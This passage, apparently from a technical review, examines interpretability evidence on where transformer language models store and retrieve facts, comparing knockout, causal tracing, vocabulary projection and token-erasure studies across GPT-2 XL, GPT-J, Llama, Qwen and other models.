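This is weaker evidence against the original metric than it may seem, because there were only about seven versions of each model and the rate came from the last layer, where the model is preparing to predict the next word. The top tokens after "reinforcement learning" might be "algorithm" or "is", however much the model has learned about the topic. In a separate analysis that followed GPT-2 XL during its extra training, the rate did tend to be higher for versions that finished on AI papers. The results are a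 good reason not to use the last-layer rate as a test score, but they don't show that the rate at layer 40 is meaningless.

The metric can also be too strict. Choe and colleagues point out that exact matching gives no credit for synonyms of a candidate. They replaced it with a measure of semantic similarity, which counts a token if its embedding in a separate language model is close enough to that of any candidate. Because each token is compared with more than a thousand candidates, this version has a higher chance level. That makes a wrong-subject control more important.

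### The rise from the embeddings to the upper layers

In both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the attributes rate at the last subject token rises through the layers to nearly 50%. Some of those associations could already be in the token embeddings, which carry information about meaning. For example, "iPod" is a single token in the models' vocabulary, and its embedding could be close to that of "Apple" before any layer acts on it.

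Geva and colleagues therefore applied the metric to the embeddings of the name's tokens. They projected each embedding separately and recorded the highest rate for each name. They also projected the average of the embeddings as a rough stand-in for the whole name.

| Vector | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens (calculated) | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Mean embedding of the name | 4.1% | 11.5% |
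| Best single token's embedding | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Subject representation in the upper layers | close to 50% | close to 50% |

The mean embedding in GPT-2 XL does little better than chance. The best single token does much better, although taking the highest of several values raises the result. A name like "Pietro Mennea" is split into four fragments, each of which may contain little information. The layers evidently add a great deal to the embeddings, but the embeddings already contain some information about attributes, particularly in GPT-J.

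The rise in the rate may overstate how much the layers add. The work on the tuned lens showed that projection is least reliable in the lower layers, so the rate might rise simply because the vectors become easier to read. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely to explain the whole trend. They note that the rate is low in the embeddings and still increasing in the last few layers, where projection is a better approximation.

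The reply is convincing for the overall increase. GPT-2 XL uses the same matrix to convert tokens into embeddings and final vectors into scores, so it is natural to project the embeddings. The rate is low at the bottom and high near the top, so the model must add related information somewhere in between. But the measure works well only near the two ends of the network, so it can't reliably identify which layers in between add that information.

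### Knocking out sublayers

The second experiment avoids much of this problem by intervening in early layers and taking the measurement in a late one. Geva and colleagues call the method sublayer knockout:

1. They ran the prompt normally and measured the attributes rate of the subject representation at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, where it is high.
2. They ran the prompt again and set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive layers, leaving attention in place.
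3. They measured the rate at layer 40 again.
4. They repeated the procedure with windows starting at different layers, and then did the same for attention outputs.

Knocking out the MLPs starting at layer 1 sets the terms m(1) to m(10) in the residual stream equation to zero. The vector still receives the attention outputs from those layers, and later layers process it as usual.

Knocking out the early MLPs reduced the attributes rate by about 88% on average, while knocking out attention reduced it by less than 30%. If the original rate were 50%, it would fall to about 6% in the first case and stay above 35% in the second. Without its early MLPs, the model produces a subject representation that scores little better than the mean embedding of the name.

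The researchers also measured the rate at other layers above the window. Removing MLP outputs again reduced it dramatically, while removing attention outputs had a milder effect. They report similar trends in GPT-J, where they measured the rate at layer 22. That layer is 79% of the way through the model, close to the relative depth of layer 40 in GPT-2 XL (83%).

The modest effect of attention is surprising, because the last subject token can receive information about the rest of the name only through attention. The effect may be modest partly because each window covers only ten layers, so attention can still bring in the missing words in earlier or later layers. The final token can also be informative enough by itself to evoke many of the right associations. After "Music" alone, a model could already favour "song" and "album", which would probably both count as attributes of Beats Music.

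### Why a large loss doesn't identify the source

The 88% reduction also reflects changes in what later layers contribute, since they build on what the early MLPs add. It therefore doesn't mean that the early MLPs wrote 88% of the attributes.

Suppose 25 of a model's top 50 tokens at layer 40 are attributes of the subject. The early MLPs write five of them and add a signal that identifies the subject. Later MLPs use that signal to write the other 20. Removing the early MLPs then eliminates nearly all 25 attributes, even though they wrote only five. The experiment measures everything that depends on the early MLPs, including the attributes that later layers write using their outputs.

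Geva and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that factual associations are spread across the early MLPs as well as the middle layers. That is plausible, but the result is stronger evidence that the model needs the early MLPs to build a rich subject representation.

Some of the damage may also occur because setting outputs to zero puts the model in an unusual state. The study's discussion of limitations covers projection and information leaking around blocked attention, but not this effect.

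The attention knockout is a partial control, because deleting ten attention outputs is also abnormal and does much less damage. But if early MLP outputs are larger than attention outputs, deleting the MLP outputs moves the vector further from its normal range.

Kukreja and colleagues provide a better check. In their five models, setting the early MLP outputs at the subject to zero lowered the correct answer's raw score by 3.10 to 5.46. If all other scores stayed the same, a drop of 3.10 would divide the answer's odds by about 22. The answer's score also fell when the researchers replaced the activations instead of zeroing them, so the drop is not simply a side effect of using zeros.

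This experiment also measured the model's answer, whereas the original one counted words in an intermediate vector. Together, the two experiments indicate that early MLPs matter for both the associations at the name and the model's prediction. But Kukreja and colleagues caution that they cancelled complete MLP outputs, which contain more than the associations they had measured. Some of the lost support could come from removing other information the model needs, such as what kind of word the subject is.

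### Knockout in newer models

Choe and colleagues ran a version of the knockout experiment on their 17 models. They deleted outputs in windows of five layers and applied the similarity-based metric to the 50 highest-ranked tokens in each model's output.

Blocking early MLPs caused a substantial drop in most of the GPT models, in Llama-3.1-8B, and in a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the clear drop came from blocking early attention instead. Early attention was also important in most Qwen models. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen depended on both early attention and early MLPs, while the 7-billion-parameter version gave inconsistent results.

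Early MLPs are therefore important well beyond GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but they are not more important than attention in every model. The two Llama models differ on this, which suggests that model family alone doesn't explain the balance between early MLPs and attention.

As with causal tracing, a strong effect of early attention may only reflect the need to combine the tokens of a name. That need depends on how a model's tokenizer splits the name, and Choe and colleagues suggest that tokenization may explain the differences between models.

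### Earlier evidence from idioms

When a model correctly predicts a fact about an entity, it is hard to tell whether it memorised the fact or inferred it from other cues. For example, a model may predict that a person with an Italian name was born in Italy even if it has memorised nothing about that person. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by studying phrases that are difficult to complete unless the model has memorised them.

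The researchers looked for phrases with a single correct ending that a model couldn't infer from part of the phrase. For example, many liquids can be spilt, but the idiom "crying over spilt" can only end with "milk". They removed idioms shorter than four words, those whose ending several models could predict from a fragment, and those whose ending closely resembled another word in the phrase. The dataset contains 814 idioms, of which GPT-2 medium completed 364 correctly and GPT-2 large 392.

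They used vocabulary projection to follow the predicted word through the layers and found two phases. In the lower layers, the word's rank rose from the thousands to near the top, while its probability stayed close to zero. In the upper layers, its probability rose sharply, to more than 60% on average. The phases were less distinct when the model failed to complete the idiom or was continuing ordinary Wikipedia text. BERT models showed the same pattern on idioms they had memorised.

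To test whether the lower layers were responsible, Haviv and colleagues zeroed MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 of these neurons each. They used 100 memorised idioms and zeroed neurons in up to three consecutive layers at a time. In one version they zeroed the ten neurons that contributed most to each layer's output, and in the other they zeroed all the rest.

The effect of removing the rest was large in the lowest layers, declined steeply over the first ten, and declined more slowly after that. In layers 2 to 4, the removal lowered the correct word's rank by 60 places on average. In the upper layers, interventions rarely changed the predicted word, although they could reduce its probability by up to 33%. These shorter windows show how the effect varies with depth in more detail than windows of ten layers do, and the results support the view that early MLPs have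 a special role in recall.

The first layer behaved differently from the others. Zeroing all but its top ten neurons changed every prediction, and zeroing only the top ten was also highly destructive. In both cases, the correct word fell by more than 6,000 places in the model's ranking. It seems more likely that the first MLP prepares the embeddings in some general way that the rest of the network depends on than that ten neurons contain the endings of all these idioms. If GPT-2 XL has a similar layer, any knockout window that includes layer 1 will mix the effects of losing this preparation with those of losing stored associations.

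Haviv and colleagues also examined factual statements, using a dataset of 17,855 prompts that had been filtered to remove prompts with easily guessed answers. GPT-2 medium completed only 786 correctly, but those predictions went through the same two phases. The correct answer approached the top of the ranking at around layer 16 of 24. They tracked these predictions without removing neurons, so the causal evidence comes only from idioms.

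Even then, the comparison with entities is indirect. The researchers followed the vector from which the model predicts the missing word, whereas subject enrichment happens at the end of the name. The model also needs only one fixed continuation for an idiom, but must be able to answer many possible questions about a named entity. The study is still relevant to entities because it found that a model's ability to recall memorised text is especially vulnerable to damage in its early MLPs.

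### What individual neurons contribute

If early MLPs add attributes themselves, some of their neurons should have value vectors that favour words connected with the subject. Geva and colleagues looked for such neurons in layers 1 to 20 of GPT-2 XL. For each layer, they took the 100 value vectors that contributed most to the MLP's output at the subject, projected them, and read the top tokens. Their examples include the following:

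| Subject | Layer | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| United Launch Alliance, a rocket launch company | 1 | jet, aircraft, passenger, rockets, missiles |
| Yakuza 2, a video game | 2 | arcade, pixels, Wii, Minecraft, Sega |
| Leonard Bernstein, a composer | 4 | violin, opera, composer, piano, Symphony |
| Brett Hull, an ice hockey player | 4 | Athletics, League, Hockey, ESPN, NHL |
| Mark Walters, an English footballer | 10 | midfielder, striker, rebounds, touchdowns |
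| Acura ILX, a car | 19 | truck, Bicycle, cars, motorcycle, streetcar |
| Beats Music, a streaming service | 20 | Technologies, Apple, iPod, iOS, software |

These hand-picked examples show that an early MLP, even in the first layer, can add relevant words to the subject representation. They don't show how often this happens, which the researchers considered difficult to measure with either human annotators or automatic methods. The search covered 100 vectors in each of 20 layers, or 2,000 per subject, so a suitable match could turn up by luck.

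The table might show a progression from broad topics in early layers to specific facts in later ones. The neuron for Brett Hull promotes words about sport in general as well as "Hockey" and "NHL", while the one for Beats Music promotes the name of its parent company. This would also fit the earlier finding that patterns become less shallow in later layers.

Other rows don't fit as well. The layer 19 neuron for the Acura is about transport generally, including bicycles and streetcars. The layer 10 neuron for Mark Walters mixes football positions with terms from basketball and American football. The layer 2 neuron for Yakuza 2 promotes "Sega", which published the game, but "Sega" appears among other gaming words and may not reflect a specific association with Yakuza. The table has only seven examples, all of them chosen, so it can't establish a trend in either direction.

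A better test would compare a neuron's responses to similar entities. A neuron that responds to Hull, Messier and every other hockey player supplies only a general topic. One that responds to Beats Music but not to streaming services with other owners is a better candidate for storing the association with Apple. Combining broad neurons could still help, since "hockey" and "Canadian" together narrow the possibilities more than either does separately, but general topics can't identify which team a particular player joined, even in combination.

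### Attributes that become readable late

The projections of the subject representation itself create a further difficulty for the early-layer account. Geva and colleagues list the top tokens for two subjects at several depths, leaving out common words and fragments:

| Subject | GPT-2 XL, layer 25 | GPT-2 XL, layer 35 | GPT-J, layer 13 | GPT-J, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Messier | Jr, era, senior, stars | Hockey, NHL, Rangers, Oilers | Jr, ice, ring, career | hockey, NHL, ice, Canadian |
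| iPod Classic | Edition, Mini, version, speakers | iPod, Apple, Bluetooth, iOS | device, Apple, iPod, music | device, model, Music, design |

Just over halfway through GPT-2 XL, the list for Messier has almost nothing to do with hockey. It includes "Jr" and "senior", which often go with a man's name. By layer 35, at 73% of the model's depth, most of the list is about hockey. The change comes earlier in GPT-J, where "ice" is on the list at layer 13 (46% of the way through) and "NHL" at layer 17 (61%). In the same model, "Apple" is on the list for the iPod at layer 13, missing at layer 17, and back at layer 22.

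If the early MLPs of GPT-2 XL are the source of Messier's attributes, the obvious explanation for why "NHL" doesn't appear in the projection at layer 25 is that the information is already there, but in a form the output matrix can't decode. Relying heavily on this explanation would weaken the case that Geva and colleagues make for the rising attributes rate, which they consider too clear to be merely a product of the method. The rise is weaker evidence of when the model retrieves the attributes if more of it reflects a change in form.

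The two positions can both be true if the model adds some information as it goes and also converts earlier information into a more readable form. The early MLPs may have written "NHL" in a code that later layers translate, or they may have written only enough to identify Messier. Causal tracing left the same two possibilities open. In either case, deleting the early MLPs would cause a large loss at layer 40.

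## Whether the two findings conflict

The measurements in the two original papers are compatible. Deleting early MLPs can remove the attributes at the end of a name even if middle MLPs write most of them, because the middle MLPs depend on what the early ones add. Likewise, restoring middle MLP outputs can recover an answer even if early MLPs normally supply part of it.

The disagreement is over whether the early MLPs write the subject's attributes themselves or only establish which entity the name refers to, with later layers adding the attributes. The original experiments don't settle this, and later ones have only narrowed the possibilities.

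### What "early" means in each paper

Some of the apparent conflict comes from wording. Meng and colleagues call the tracing peak at the last subject token the "early site" and the one at the end of the prompt the "late site". "Early" here means only that the site comes before the other one, and they describe its layers as middle layers.

In their introduction, Geva and colleagues contrast their work with studies that focus on mid-layer MLPs, and emphasise the role of lower MLPs and attention parameters. When they discuss the knockout experiment, however, they say it extends the earlier findings by showing that associations are spread across the early MLPs as well. The experiment fits the second description better, because it shows that the attributes depend on early MLPs but doesn't rule out storage in the middle layers.

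Later papers often merge the two findings. Choe and colleagues cite both as evidence for the role of MLPs in "early" layers, although Meng and colleagues had placed their tracing results for GPT-2 XL in the middle layers. One of Choe and colleagues' experiments on early layers covers layers 0 to 15, which make up the first third of GPT-2 XL but all 16 layers of LLaMA-3.2-1B.

### Comparing relative depth

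Expressing each result as a share of the model's depth avoids this problem. Besides the two original papers, the table below uses four studies of other models:

- Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, chose a band of layers in Gemma-2-2B where severing the MLPs and severing attention had the most different effects.
- *Moir* (2026), a paper on knowledge editing, traced 100 CounterFact prompts in Qwen3-8B and other models.
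- Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays.
- Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond consistently to one entity. For 99% of 200 entities, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six layers.

The relative depths are calculated by counting the first layer as 1 and assuming that every paper except that of Geva and colleagues numbers its layers from 0.

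| Result | Model | Layers, as numbered in the paper | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing peak, whole vector | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | 15 | 33% |
| Edits that generalise best | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | 18 | 40% |
| First ten-layer knockout window | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | 1–10 | 2–21% |
| Tracing band | Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | 3–10 | 15–42% |
| Tracing peak | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 14 | 42% |
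| MLPs that look up an athlete's sport | Pythia 2.8B (32 layers) | 2–6 | 9–22% |
| Neurons that respond to one entity | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 0–5 | 4–21% |

The knockout row gives only the first of many windows. Each window removes ten layers, about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, so windows that start early can reach well into the middle layers. A window starting at layer 8 removes layers 8 to 17, which include the tracing peak (layer 15 in Meng and colleagues' numbering, layer 16 in Geva and colleagues'). Only the windows starting at layers 1 to 4 remove none of the block of MLPs that had the largest effect in the tracing experiments, so they provide the best evidence for early layers in particular. Geva and colleagues report an average loss of about 88% for "early" MLPs but don't specify in the text which starting layers that average includes.

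*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) concludes that tracing shows where representations carry factual information during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights works best. The editing result therefore doesn't independently confirm the tracing peak, even though the two are at nearby layers.

In the other rows, tracing points to layers between 15% and 42% of the way through the model, whereas the studies of lookup and entity neurons point to the first 22%. Differences between the models could explain some of this gap, but a similar gap appears within Qwen3-8B. Yona and colleagues found entity neurons concentrated in the early layers of the base version, while *Moir* reports a tracing peak at 42% in the version trained to follow instructions. Layer-skipping experiments by Hochman and colleagues give a third figure for Qwen3-8B, about layer 8 of 36.

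These figures are only roughly comparable, partly because most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts stated the relation first. The tracing data in *Moir* are also inconsistent. According to the text, effects in Qwen3-8B exceed 0.8 in all ten layers from 8 to 17, but in the paper's ranking of layers, the tenth-strongest effect is below 0.7 for every model. The location of the peak is therefore more useful here than the claim that effects are strong across a broad band of layers.

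### Why tracing can peak after the information arrives

Suppose a researcher adds noise to all the tokens of "Space Needle" and then restores the clean vector at "Needle". The tracing peak is the layer where restoring the vector helps most, which needn't be the layer where the model writes the fact.

If the researcher restores it at a very low layer, attention in the following layers can still bring in noisy information from "Space". At a very high layer, attention heads at the end of the prompt may already have copied information from the noisy version. Restoration should work best in between, after the model has combined the words of the name but before attention has moved the information to the final position.

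In GPT-2 XL, the final position collects information from the subject fairly late. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the subject, nine layers at a time. The probability of the answer fell most, by up to 60%, when they blocked the middle-upper layers. A tracing peak a third of the way through the model fits this timing equally well whether the model wrote "Seattle" at layer 5 or at layer 14.

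This explanation applies to restoring whole vectors. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs, the most effective window of layers was also in the middle, which is more direct evidence that the MLPs there contribute something. But this method leaves noise elsewhere in the residual stream, and clean early outputs may have little effect because they reach later layers mixed with that noise.

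### Two designs that the experiments can confuse

A model with only two MLPs shows what each experiment can and can't distinguish. The early MLP acts at the last subject token, followed by the middle MLP. After both have acted, the vector there contains 1.0 unit of the attribute "Seattle", which attention can read.

In Design A, the early MLP writes only a signal that identifies the Space Needle. The middle MLP responds to this signal by writing the full 1.0 unit.

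In Design B, the early MLP writes 0.6 units of "Seattle" itself. The middle MLP adds the remaining 0.4, but only if the 0.6 is already present.

Design A works like Model A in the earlier discussion of tracing. Design B differs from Model B because its early MLP writes the attribute in a form that attention can already use. Suppose also that neither MLP writes anything about Seattle when noise hides the name. The table shows how much of the attribute each experiment would find.

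| Experiment | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Remove the early MLP | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the middle MLP | 0 | 0.6 |
| Corrupt the name, restore the early MLP's output | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Corrupt the name, restore the middle MLP's output | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Corrupt the name, restore the early MLP's output, freeze the middle MLP in its corrupted state | 0 | 0.6 |
| Measure the attribute between the two MLPs | 0 | 0.6 |

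Removing the early MLP eliminates the attribute in both designs, even though that MLP writes none of it in Design A and most of it in Design B. We therefore can't infer from a large loss after early knockout which design a real model resembles. A near-total loss does, however, show that the later contributions depend on the earlier ones, because if the middle MLP in Design B added its 0.4 units unconditionally, removing the early MLP would leave 0.4.

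Removing the middle MLP is more informative, because it leaves 0.6 units in Design B and none in Design A. Geva and colleagues moved their knockout window through the layers and singled out the early MLPs as the ones whose removal is destructive, which somewhat favours Design B. However, they give no percentage in the text for windows in the middle of the model. Also, if many MLPs can convert an identity into attributes, the model might recover from losing ten of them even if it works like Design A.

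Restoring the early MLP's output also gives the same result in both designs, because the middle MLP can still add its contribution. Restoring the middle MLP's output gives different results, but the difference is hard to measure in a real network. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the best window of MLPs recovered 6.6 of the 18.6 percentage points lost to noise, or about 35%. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the fact those layers write, because the rest of the name was still noisy and probabilities don't rise in proportion to information.

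*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports that causal tracing gave the first MLP of a small, trained two-layer transformer a higher score than the second. Design B predicts this order, with 1.0 for the early MLP and 0.4 for the middle one, whereas Design A predicts a tie. But this result is limited evidence about the difference between early and middle layers, because the model's first layer is also its halfway point.

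The last row of the table corresponds to vocabulary projection, provided the output matrix can decode the attribute at that depth. A high reading between the two MLPs would be good evidence for Design B. A low reading would be ambiguous, because the attribute could be absent or present in a form the output matrix can't decode. The absence of hockey terms from Mark Messier's projection at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL is ambiguous in the same way.

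The original papers also measured different outcomes. Geva and colleagues counted related words at the subject, while Meng and colleagues measured the probability of one answer at the end of the prompt. If attention needs only 0.5 units of "Seattle" to produce the right answer, the model in Design B would still answer correctly without its middle MLP. Checking only the answer would then make that MLP look unimportant, even though it normally writes 40% of the attribute.

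### What the severing test adds

The severing test corresponds to the row in which the middle MLP stays corrupted. It can distinguish the two designs because it stops the middle MLP from using the restored information. In GPT-2 XL, clean vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect under this test, which at first looks like evidence for Design A.

However, the test freezes every later MLP at that token, including the remaining early ones. If a researcher restores the vector at layer 2, for example, the MLPs from layer 3 onwards are frozen. Recovery should then fail in both designs, since most of the early MLPs are frozen too. Restoring a vector from the end of the early layers, perhaps around layer 10, would be a better test. With the middle MLPs frozen, this should have almost no effect under Design A but a substantial one under Design B.

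Meng and colleagues describe a transition across the middle layers, where the effects in higher layers depend little on later MLPs. A gradual transition would fit Design B, but it would also fit a version of Design A in which several middle MLPs each convert part of the identity into attributes.

Besides failing to contribute to the correct answer, the frozen MLPs may favour a wrong one, because they repeat the outputs they gave for the noisy name. Suppose the early MLP writes 0.6 units of "Seattle", as in Design B, and the frozen middle MLP writes 0.7 units of "Chicago". The model will probably answer "Chicago", although it has already retrieved more than half of the correct attribute. As with Model B, a middle MLP may also be necessary without storing the fact, because it translates the fact into another form.

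Geva and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids the frozen outputs. They took the vectors at the subject's tokens from early in the model (the embeddings, or the vectors after layer 1, 5, 10 or 20) and gave them directly to attention in later layers, skipping the enrichment in between. They then checked how often the answer was the top token in the projection of an attention output at the final position.

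Using early vectors reduced this rate by up to 50%, while blocking all attention to the subject reduced it from 68% to 30%. So in the worst case, using early vectors worked little better than blocking access to the subject. This is good evidence that attention depends on the enrichment. But to choose between the designs, we would need to know how well the vector from layer 10 worked, and the maximum loss doesn't show that.

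A more specific approach is to change only the information that passes from an MLP to the attention heads that retrieve the answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) did something similar in Gemma-2-9B with 64 facts:

1. It identified the components that affect the output directly by moving the fact to the last token or decoding it there.
2. It patched each MLP's output into those components and measured the change in the logit difference between correct and incorrect answers.
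3. It kept the MLPs that changed the difference by more than 0.02, for use in removing or editing facts.

If the patch affects only the direct route from each MLP to the heads, the early MLP should score 0 in Design A and 0.6 in Design B. If the patched information can also pass through later MLPs, the early MLP's score includes their contributions, and the result is ambiguous again. The paper looks for MLPs that cause the relevant representations to form, which could include both direct and indirect contributions.

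### Do other model families show the same pattern?

Choe and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering 17 models. They found that early MLPs were important in most GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention had an unusually large role in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen.

The three methods give different results for the Qwen-type models. The table shows the results for the four models the paper focuses on. For the severing test, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to find the layers where the tracing effect was most concentrated. They then severed those layers and measured how much of the effect disappeared.

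| Model | Prominent when restored | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing MLPs | Clear loss when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Early MLPs | 31% | 70% | Early MLPs |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Early MLPs | 11% | 89% | Early MLPs |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Early attention | 8% | 84% | Early attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Early attention | about 0% | 84% | Early attention |

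Severing MLPs did slightly less damage in the two Qwen-type models than in LLaMA, but more than in GPT-2 XL, so these models still depend on their MLPs. Choe and colleagues give more weight to the zeroing results because information can get around a severed attention layer by other routes. That is a good reason to doubt the small losses from severing attention, but not the large losses from severing MLPs.

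The choice of method also matters for LLaMA-3.2-3B. Restoring attention outputs at the last subject token had no clear effect in this model, but zeroing early attention caused a clear drop in related words. Researchers who ran only the first experiment could have reached the opposite conclusion from those who ran only the second.

### Does Qwen store facts in attention?

Early attention in Qwen models may only combine the tokens of a name, which would weaken the claim that it stores facts. Choe and colleagues built 100 prompts with single-token subjects to test this. Early attention still had a stronger effect in the two small Qwen-type models than in the GPT models, and early MLPs remained prominent in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B.

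This result weakens the objection, since a single-token name has no other parts to combine. But it doesn't show that attention stores the facts. A token can attend to itself, so the attention output saved from a clean run may contain a transformed copy of the subject's own clean embedding. Restoring that output would also restore the subject's identity, and later MLPs could then supply the attributes even if attention stored none of them.

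The MLP neurons for specific entities that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B are also evidence against the view that factual recall happens mainly in attention. Suppressing one of these neurons often impaired recall about the matching entity while leaving recall about other entities largely unaffected. Similar evidence was weaker in the other six models they tested.

With single-token subjects, the token right after the name also had a larger effect in all the models shown. Choe and colleagues suggest that when a name is short, the model has few positions at which to accumulate information, so it may continue doing so at the next token. If so, measuring only at the last subject token would miss part of the process for such names.

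The cause of the difference between families is still unknown. Choe and colleagues compared several features of the models:

- **MLP width.** Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 8,960 neurons per MLP layer. LLaMA-3.2-1B has fewer and LLaMA-3.1-8B has more, but MLPs are prominent in both.
- **Number of attention heads.** Early attention is prominent in Qwen models with a total of 336 heads and in others with 1,920. GPT-2 XL falls between them, with 1,200, and relies on MLPs.
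- **Type of attention.** The LLaMA and Qwen models all use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their parameters, yet their results differ.
- **Vocabulary size.** LLaMA-3.2-1B has about 128,000 tokens, much closer to Qwen's 152,000 than to GPT-2 XL's 50,000, but its results resemble those of GPT-2 XL.

The number of layers doesn't explain the difference either. Meng and colleagues suggested that models with fewer layers might need to concentrate attention to the name in their first few layers. But Choe and colleagues found no clear attention effect at the last subject token in GPT-2 small (12 layers) or GPT-2 medium (24 layers), but did find one in GPT-2 large (36 layers). They suspect the difference comes from several design choices interacting with how each model was trained.

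### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a replication in 2026 is a study by Park and Jo, who used both restoration and removal on LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models. They traced the models, knocked out MLPs, and used a gradient-based method to estimate how much each location contributed. All three methods pointed to the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token, which makes it less likely that the location is a side effect of one method. The results don't show whether the models resemble Design A or Design B, because early MLPs are necessary in both.

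*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) adds little to the comparison between early and middle MLPs. It claims to find recall in early and middle layers across the Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral families, but it describes experiments only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. It measures activity at the final token of the prompt, not at the subject. The layers it classifies as specialised for recall range from layer 3 to layer 25 of a 28-layer model.

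LLaVA-style models offer a different kind of test because they may have to recall facts about an entity that the prompt shows in an image but doesn't name. They combine an image encoder with an existing language model. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that early MLP and attention sublayers at the entity's tokens were important in every text-only language model examined. In the LLaVA-style models built on them, only the later site at the end of the prompt was active. The paper hypothesises that these models' failure to use early MLPs is a key reason their factual recall breaks down.

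If that is right, it poses a problem for a simple version of Design A, in which the middle MLPs hold the attributes and need only a signal that identifies the entity. In that version, an entity identified slightly late should still get its attributes, as long as the signal arrives before the middle layers. The early MLPs may instead do a part of the retrieval that later layers can't easily do. But the signal from an image may arrive after the middle layers, or in a form that their MLPs can't use, and then recall would fail in Design A too.

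## Recognising an entity and retrieving its attributes

Early layers could contribute to factual recall by recognising which entity a string of tokens names, or by retrieving that entity's attributes. Recognition gives later layers an identity code, a vector that distinguishes the entity from others but doesn't contain its attributes. Retrieval adds the attributes to the vector. In Design A, the early MLP only recognises the Space Needle, while in Design B it also retrieves part of the attribute "Seattle".

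With a name like "Michael Jordan", the model has to recognise the entity before it can retrieve the right attributes. Many people have the first name Michael, and "Jordan" could also be the country. An MLP that responded to "Jordan" alone might add "Amman" to the vector instead of "basketball".

Early MLPs may do more than combine tokens. In some of the models that Choe and colleagues tested, early MLPs also mattered for famous one-token names, such as "iPod", which have no parts to combine.

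The model can combine the tokens of an invented name, such as "Torvald Quinsley", and may infer that they refer to a man, but it has no facts about him to retrieve. Combining the tokens isn't enough if two people share a name. Only the surrounding text can indicate whether "Michael Jordan" refers to the basketball player or the well-known computer scientist.

### How models merge tokens

Detokenization is the merging of several tokens into one unit. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2022. They had found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which their model received as "Libert" and "arian". The 2025 paper treats the early construction of a representation for "Beats Music" as another example.

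Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, investigated which sublayers merge a word's tokens. They split words that are normally a single token in Llama-2-7B, then compared the vector for each split word with its normal vector using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Near the end of the model, "po" + "or" had a similarity of 0.91 to the normal vector for "poor", but "err" + "or" reached only 0.48 with "error".

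They then copied the output of one sublayer from a successful run into a failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. In pairs like this one, which differ in the first token, copying the attention output of the model's second layer moved the result 53% of the way. In pairs that differ in the second token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying that attention output moved it only 1% of the way, while copying the same layer's MLP output moved it 53%. Attention therefore brings in some information about the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with the current one, as the toy MLP did for "Beats Music".

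Busigin and Pinter also argue that the MLP isn't looking words up in a discrete key-value memory, because scaling its output changed the result smoothly. But this test can't rule out a lookup, since adding half of a retrieved value vector would also give an intermediate result.

Across twelve models, the merging took place mostly in the first 6% to 30% of layers. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position embeddings, which represent token order inside the attention calculation, and five to ten in models that add a learned position vector to each embedding. GPT-J uses the rotary method and GPT-2 XL uses learned position vectors. These figures come from ordinary words that fit into a single token, so the timing could differ for names.

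### Token erasure

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) studies names, testing whether the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars" still contains the information that the previous token was "Star".

The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a nearby token from the vector at one layer. The predicted token ranged from three positions back to one position ahead. They trained probes for all 32 layers of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b on 428,000 tokens of general text, then tested them on CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b).

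At the last token of a subject, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Most other tokens, including the earlier tokens of the name, didn't show this drop. It also occurred at the last tokens of other named entities and of multi-token words in Wikipedia, which suggests that the models process names and long words in a similar way.

Feucht and colleagues turned this erasure effect into a score for any sequence of tokens. They measured how much the probability of each correct token fell between layers 1 and 9, added the drops for tokens inside the sequence, subtracted those for tokens outside it, and divided by the number of measurements. A high score should mark a sequence that the model treats as a unit. On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences the method found in Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, and 5% in Llama-3-8b. The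 method also missed most such words and names in the text. The erasure is clear on average but doesn't reliably identify individual units.

A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is gone. The probes were trained on tokens of all kinds, and the model may represent previous tokens differently at the end of a name. Even if the information is gone, erasure doesn't show what replaced it, because either an identity code or a set of attributes could overwrite "Star". Testing invented names would help, since the same erasure in those names would come from merging tokens rather than recalling facts. However, Feucht and colleagues tested only entities that the models had learned.

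### The inner lexicon

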